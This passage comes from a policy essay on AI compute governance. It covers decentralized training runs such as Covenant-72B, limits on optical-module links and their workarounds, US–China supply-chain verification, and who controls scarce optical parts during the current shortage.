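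*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of the same name, which was then the largest trained over the internet. Contributors could join and leave freely. Each trained for 20 minutes, then exchanged compressed model updates for an average of 70 seconds, so the GPUs spent 94.5% of their time computing. The reported connection speeds of 500 megabits a second for downloads and 110 for uploads look too low for this. The compression figures imply that each contributor had to upload about 2 gigabytes per exchange, which would take over two minutes at 110 megabits a second. The real links were probably faster, or the figures apply to each GPU.

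Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which had trained on nearly twice as much text. But Llama 2 dates from 2023, and training Covenant-72B took about 5 × 10^23 operations, roughly an eightieth of the total for Llama 3.1 405B.

Its methods also fit within Scher and Thiergart's assumptions. Lidin and colleagues compressed the data about 73-fold relative to two-byte corrections and exchanged it every 30 steps, which together reduced communication by a factor of about 2,200. Scher and Thiergart allowed for a factor of 10,000. Their one-megabit limit therefore still looks strict enough, though the margin is not large for a rule meant to last many years.

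Volunteers training models over the internet are unlikely to catch up with the largest companies soon. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) finds that the largest internet training runs had used about a thousandth as much compute as Grok 4, then the largest known run. The compute used in internet runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while that of the largest runs overall had grown fivefold a year. At those rates, the gap would close in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that volunteers can collect enough GPUs this decade, which it considers a bigger obstacle than bandwidth.

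A government or large company that already had the GPUs would be a more serious problem for a cap on modules. Training Llama 3.1 405B takes about 8 terabytes of memory, and one GB300 rack has about 20. Each rack could therefore train its own copy of the model using copper links internally, and exchange results with the other racks over a single optical link. With one 800G link per rack, 100,000 GPUs would need about 2,800 modules instead of several hundred thousand.

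This would waste a lot of computing power. Epoch AI estimates that splitting a DiLoCo run among eight groups has the same effect as losing a third of the computation, and that a run with 10,000 groups might need six times as much computation as ordinary training. By the same rough extrapolation, a run split among about 1,400 racks would need four times as much, so 100,000 GPUs would do the work of about 25,000. Nobody has tested the method with anywhere near that many groups. If the estimate is right, even an extremely strict module quota would reduce the operator's training capacity by less than taking away four-fifths of its GPUs would.

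Scher and Thiergart worry that a government could hide a large training run by spreading it across many small sites. A site with 5,000 GB300s would draw about 11 megawatts, as an ordinary data centre might, so they recommend tracking the chips instead of searching for the buildings.

### Ordinary cloud work, inference and reinforcement learning

General cloud data centres use many of the same modules as AI clusters, so a strict limit would affect companies that train no models. Exempting those companies would make diversion easy. If 1% of the 92 million modules that TrendForce expects in 2026 were diverted, they could connect between 150,000 and 460,000 GPUs.

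Limits on long links also do little to restrict the use of finished models (inference), which takes up 80 to 90% of AI computing at some companies, according to estimates cited by Sastry and colleagues. The limits therefore suit an agreement that aims to stop large training runs while leaving useful services alone, but they would help little if the danger comes from millions of copies of a model that already exists.

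Scher and Thiergart suggest that very small pods could restrict inference with the largest models. They note that eight H100s do not have enough memory to hold Llama 3.1 405B at two bytes per parameter. But four GB300s do, so regulators would have to keep shrinking the pods as chips gain memory.

Reinforcement learning makes the distinction between training and inference less clear. The model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that score well. Generating the attempts is inference, and machines separate from the ones updating the model can do it with a slightly outdated copy. According to Epoch AI, over 800 computers contributed to INTELLECT-2, a 2025 project in which generating attempts took four times as much computation as updating the model.

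A pod behind a one-megabit limit could easily send out its attempts, which are only text, but receiving the updated model would be slow because the model is much larger. With one fast transfer every 48 hours, the pod's copy could be two days old, whereas developers usually work with copies only two to five updates behind. The limit would slow reinforcement learning too, but how much depends on how well developers learn to use old copies or compress the updates.

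### Working through American parts or with Beijing

A group of countries led by the United States could not easily run a licensing system for modules, because Chinese companies make most of them. Instead, the group would have to control the DSPs and lasers that those companies buy. Marvell and Broadcom could report how many DSPs they sell to each module maker, which would give regulators a rough maximum for the number of fast modules worldwide. The reports would not show where the modules went or include linear modules, which have no DSP.

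American officials could threaten to withhold DSPs from any module maker that refused to identify its customers. Carrying out the threat would hurt American companies, since they make up most of those customers. It would also encourage China to develop its own DSPs faster, after which the module makers' reports on their customers would be much less useful.

The divided supply chain would be more useful if China and the United States both wanted an agreement. American companies would know how many DSPs they had sold, and Chinese companies would know how many modules they had built and shipped. Each government could check the other's figures against its own. A large stock of modules would be difficult to hide as long as neither country could make every part alone.

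Both governments would still learn more by tracking GPUs than by tracking optical modules. They might find it easier to agree on modules, though, because modules are less sensitive than AI chips and both sides already trade them. A shared register of module shipments could be a modest first step, but it would not be enough to verify a limit on training.

### The shortage as an unplanned limit

A shortage of optical parts can slow AI development even if nobody intends it to. But when several inputs are scarce, the scarcest one limits how fast development can go, and adding more of the others makes little difference. Goujon and colleagues consider energy supply and transmission the main constraint on new data centres outside China. A memory shortage is also limiting the supply of switches.

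The supply of optics probably limits how well the GPUs in a cluster are connected more than how many there are. Cutting the top layer of a three-layer network to a seventh of full bandwidth, as Meta did for Llama 3.1 405B, saves about 29% of the optical modules. An operator could therefore absorb the 17 to 29% shortfall that AOI's figures imply without leaving any GPUs unconnected, but not the 60 to 70% shortfalls that some suppliers and analysts report for the scarcest products.

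There is little public evidence that many GPUs are idle for lack of optical modules. The biggest buyers can outbid others for the modules they need. If power or GPUs became easier to get, optics could become the tightest constraint, especially as scale-up networks also begin to use lasers.

An accidental limit like this is a poor substitute for policy. It mainly slows mid-sized cloud companies, while the developers of the most powerful models are the last to run short. It will also end when the new factories open, even if AI is no safer by then.

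### Who decides who gets the parts

While supply is short, a few companies decide who can build large networks and when. Lumentum, Coherent and AXT do this by choosing which orders to fill first. Nvidia has more influence than most buyers because it has invested in Lumentum and Coherent. It also sells GPUs, switches and modules to companies that compete with each other. None of these companies has to publish how it allocates scarce products, and customers whose orders are delayed have nobody to appeal to.

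This resembles governance in its effects, since it helps determine who can train the largest models. But the companies mostly want to earn money and keep important customers, and there is no sign that they consider whether a buyer will develop AI safely. Their power is also limited, because buyers are signing up more suppliers and competition authorities can block mergers or punish a company that abuses a dominant position.

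Governments could take a larger role without running the market. They could require the largest suppliers to report, in confidence if necessary, how much of their future output they have promised and to whom. Under the Defense Production Act, the US government can also order companies to fill certain contracts first, as it did for medical supplies during the pandemic. It could use the same power to prioritize orders for public research. Reserving one in every thousand optical modules expected to ship this year would supply more than 35 university clusters of 1,000 GPUs each.
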